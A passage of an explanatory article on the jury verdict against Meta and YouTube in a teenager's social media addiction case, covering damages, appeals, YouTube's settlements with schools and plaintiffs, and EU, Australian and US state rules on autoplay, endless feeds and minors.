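Lanier answered with Project Myst, a study in which Meta had surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. He said it found that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially vulnerable to addiction, and that parental supervision and controls made little difference. If this is right, Kaley's difficult childhood doesn't clear the companies, because it could have made her easier to harm. But the study was Meta's and covered teenagers in general, so it provides little direct evidence about YouTube or Kaley.

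The medical evidence against YouTube was thin. Li reminded jurors that Kaley had said under oath she wasn't addicted to YouTube. He said about 10,000 pages of medical records mentioned YouTube only once, when she used a video to help her sleep while anxious. Much of the harm she described in her testimony came from comparing herself with others, using beauty filters and slipping off to the school bathroom to count likes. Some of those likes may have been on YouTube, where she had posted many videos, but the filters and selfies Lanier showed the jury came from Instagram.

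### What the jury decided

The jury of seven women and five men deliberated for more than 40 hours. On 25 March they answered yes to all seven questions about each company, TPI Media Group reported. For YouTube, their answers amounted to these findings:

- YouTube was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and this was a substantial factor in harming Kaley.
- YouTube knew that its platform was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it.
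- YouTube failed to warn adequately of the danger, although a reasonable company in its position would have done so.
- The failure to warn was also a substantial factor in harming her.

*Verdict form YouTube* gives the wording of the questions about warnings. The description of the second finding follows Huamani and Ortutay's account and may make the finding sound stronger than it was, because California's standard instruction for this kind of claim lets jurors answer yes if a company reasonably should have known of a danger, even if nobody there knew.

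Michigan Public reported that the jury found the apps "were deliberately built to be addictive", but negligence means a failure to take reasonable care and does not require that intention. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each answer, and two consistently disagreed with the rest about liability.

The jurors set Kaley's compensation at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed punitive damages. According to *Verdict form compensatory damages and claim of punitive conduct*, Kaley had to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than negligence requires. California's legal definition of malice includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so the jury did not have to find that YouTube wanted to hurt anyone.

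| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The 30% was YouTube's share of the harm jurors attributed to Meta and YouTube together, not of everything that had gone wrong in Kaley's life. The form listed only those two companies, and their percentages had to add up to 100, so jurors could not assign a share to her family, to bullying or to the apps that had settled. If jurors thought the two companies together had caused a quarter of her suffering, YouTube's share of the total would be 7.5% (0.30 × 0.25).

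### One viewer and everyone else

Jurors had to decide what had probably happened to one person. A "substantial factor" has to be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the main cause, and it may cause the harm only in combination with other factors. The verdict is therefore some evidence that YouTube's design can contribute to serious harm in a vulnerable child, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

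Suppose a feature seriously harmed one viewer in 10,000. Among 20 million young viewers, 2,000 would have good claims, and juries could correctly find for all of them even though the other 19,998,000 had come to no serious harm. Harm that rare could still justify a warning or a safer default, especially if the change barely inconvenienced other viewers. Researchers would need a representative sample or an experiment to estimate how common the harm is. Kaley's case can't provide that estimate because she was neither typical nor chosen at random.

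The number of lawsuits doesn't measure it either. *YouTube Addiction Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026), an article on a site that advertises for lawyers, reported 3,824 cases pending in the federal group on 1 October, up from 3,208 a month earlier. That 19% rise reflects how quickly lawyers sign up clients rather than how quickly young people become ill.

The jurors also did not test the main claim about self-control. They did not compare the time Kaley spent on YouTube with the time she had meant to spend, or with the time she would have spent if autoplay had been off. Someone who watches more than she wants but does not become depressed has little legal recourse.

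The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that plaintiffs should not win just by calling a platform addictive, and should have to identify a particular design choice, a foreseeable risk, a reasonable precaution and a causal link to the injury. The case against autoplay at night meets the first three conditions quite well, since YouTube's staff suggested in 2018 that it might disrupt sleep and that the company could limit it. The causal link would still be hard to prove for any one teenager, because she might have stayed up anyway.

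### The judge's ruling and the appeals

Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She made a similar finding about YouTube.

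"Substantial evidence" here means enough for a reasonable jury to reach the verdict, even if a judge thinks another jury might reasonably have decided the other way. Kuhl also upheld the punitive damages and ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment's free-speech protections shielded the companies, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026).

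YouTube filed notice of its appeal on 13 July, less than a week after Meta. Huamani (2026), in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, reported that the company's lawyers would set out their arguments in later filings. At trial they had compared YouTube to television and denied that it was social media. That distinction has limited bearing on the charge of exploitation, because a television service can also start the next programme automatically and keep someone up too late.

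The appeal could affect far more than the $1.8 million that YouTube owes. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* points out that a trial verdict does not bind other courts. But a published ruling on Section 230 from California's appeal courts would guide judges in the roughly 1,600 other cases in that state. If the appeal judges decide that autoplay and endless feeds are just ways of presenting other people's videos, many of those cases could fail, even if the features do cause harm.

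### Why YouTube settled other cases

YouTube has not faced another jury over these claims. In May, a month before the first federal trial over a school's claim, it settled with the Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, which has fewer than 2,000 students. Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026) reported that YouTube paid slightly more than $2 million and agreed to provide training. Meta paid $9 million, and Snap and TikTok paid $8 million each. The schools had asked for the cost of counselling and other help for students, so the case was more about public spending than any one child's illness.

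On 23 June, YouTube settled with a Florida teenager known as R.K.C., whose case was due to be the second Los Angeles trial. Mion (2026) reported in *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction* that the teenager had accused YouTube of harming his mental health. The terms are confidential. A Google spokesperson said the company's focus remained on "building age-appropriate products and parental controls", according to Novak Jones (2026) in *Google’s YouTube settles case over social media harm to children*.

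The next Los Angeles trial, with two young plaintiffs, was due to begin on 28 October. Levine still listed YouTube as a defendant on 9 October, but CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* named only Meta and Snap. Neither source explains how YouTube left the case. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported that Meta then settled with one plaintiff during jury selection. Snap settled with both on 2 November, which Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* said ended the trial before it had properly begun.

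The largest deal is not yet final. Bloomberg reported on 20 November that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay about $3 billion to thousands of American school districts, which would be the largest corporate settlement ever reached with them. Bloomberg cited unnamed people who knew about the talks, and Google declined to comment. A majority of the districts must accept the deal, which will probably take a few months.

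At Breathitt's rate of just over $1,000 per student, $3 billion would cover fewer than three million students. Thousands of districts would probably have many more than that, so most would receive less per student than Breathitt did. The lower rate would be unsurprising because Breathitt, unlike most of the others, was about to take YouTube to trial.

Settlements are poor evidence of what YouTube's design does to people. If a company has an 80% chance of winning a trial that would cost $3 million to defend, and expects to pay $1.8 million if it loses, its expected cost is 3 + 0.2 × 1.8 = $3.36 million. It would save money by settling for $3 million, even though it would probably win. Settling also keeps more documents and testimony out of open court. But a company that thought the claims were hopeless would be unlikely to offer $3 billion.

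For viewers, the changes to the product may matter more than the money. The school deal includes additional safeguards for teenagers, but Bloomberg's report does not describe them. Meta's August settlement with almost every American state includes a payment of up to $18 billion and a two-hour daily limit on teenagers' scrolling. YouTube's comparable limit on Shorts applies only if a parent sets it.

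The next federal trial in a school district's case is due to start in February 2027. The district, in Tucson, Arizona, has about 40,000 students and is suing Meta, TikTok and Snap. Thousands of individual claims against YouTube remain active.

### Europe's guidelines on minors

Regulators can change a feature for every child without proving that it harmed any particular one. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It advised platforms to turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default, and to avoid endless scrolling and other designs that encourage excessive use. It also advised them to base recommendations more on what children say they want and less on their clicks and viewing time.

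The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether YouTube and other platforms obey the law, which is binding. In October 2025 the Commission asked YouTube for information about its age checks and recommender system. YouTube already follows the advice on autoplay for signed-in teenagers, but Shorts remains an endless feed.

The Commission drew on published research, a public consultation and discussions with young people. The experiments with Netflix viewers and preschoolers support the advice on autoplay fairly directly. The case for giving more weight to children's stated wishes rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

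The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with addictive design and other manipulative practices across consumer services, for adults as well as children. It based the plan on a 2024 review of consumer law, which estimated that harmful online practices cost Europeans at least €7.9 billion a year. That total covers problems such as misleading subscriptions, so it is not the cost of endless feeds. The Commission scheduled its proposal for late 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act does not yet restrict anything on YouTube.

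### Australia's age limit

Australia restricted accounts instead of particular features. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government first planned to exempt YouTube but changed its mind in July 2025 on the advice of its online safety regulator. In the regulator's survey of children aged 10 to 15, 37% of those who had come across harmful material said they had most recently done so on YouTube. The regulator also pointed to features such as autoplay and endless feeds.

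The survey covers what children saw, not whether they could stop watching. A service that almost every child uses will also account for many such encounters, even if each hour on it is fairly safe.

The ban does not cover YouTube Kids, so young children can keep using it. Older children can still watch the main service without signing in, but YouTube warned that they would lose the break and bedtime reminders that come with a teenager's account. The law could therefore remove both some personalised recommendations and settings meant to help children stop watching. Researchers will have to measure whether children watch less as a result.

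### American laws on "addictive feeds"

California and New York have targeted the feed most directly, with 2024 laws that bar platforms from showing a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or rank other people's posts using information about the user or their device. YouTube's home page, "Up next" list and Shorts appear to fit this definition, while search results and channels that a child has chosen to follow generally do not.

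This definition of "addictive" is unusual because it depends on how software chooses videos, not on how people respond to them. A feed of only maths lessons would count if it used a child's viewing history. The approach is easy to enforce because nobody has to measure addiction, but it would remove helpful personalisation as well as harmful personalisation. Lukoff's survey offers some support for the approach, since none of the people who mentioned subscriptions said that subscriptions reduced their control.

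Both states also restrict notifications at night, and California restricts them during school hours. Supporters in New York cited research in which children who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, though this is only a correlation.

The laws have been slow to take effect. New York's will apply 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025. Also in September 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its law while a technology trade group's case against it continued. Google filed its own challenge that November, arguing that the restrictions violate the First Amendment. California is due to start requiring platforms to check users' ages in January 2027. Until then, its feed restrictions apply only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor.
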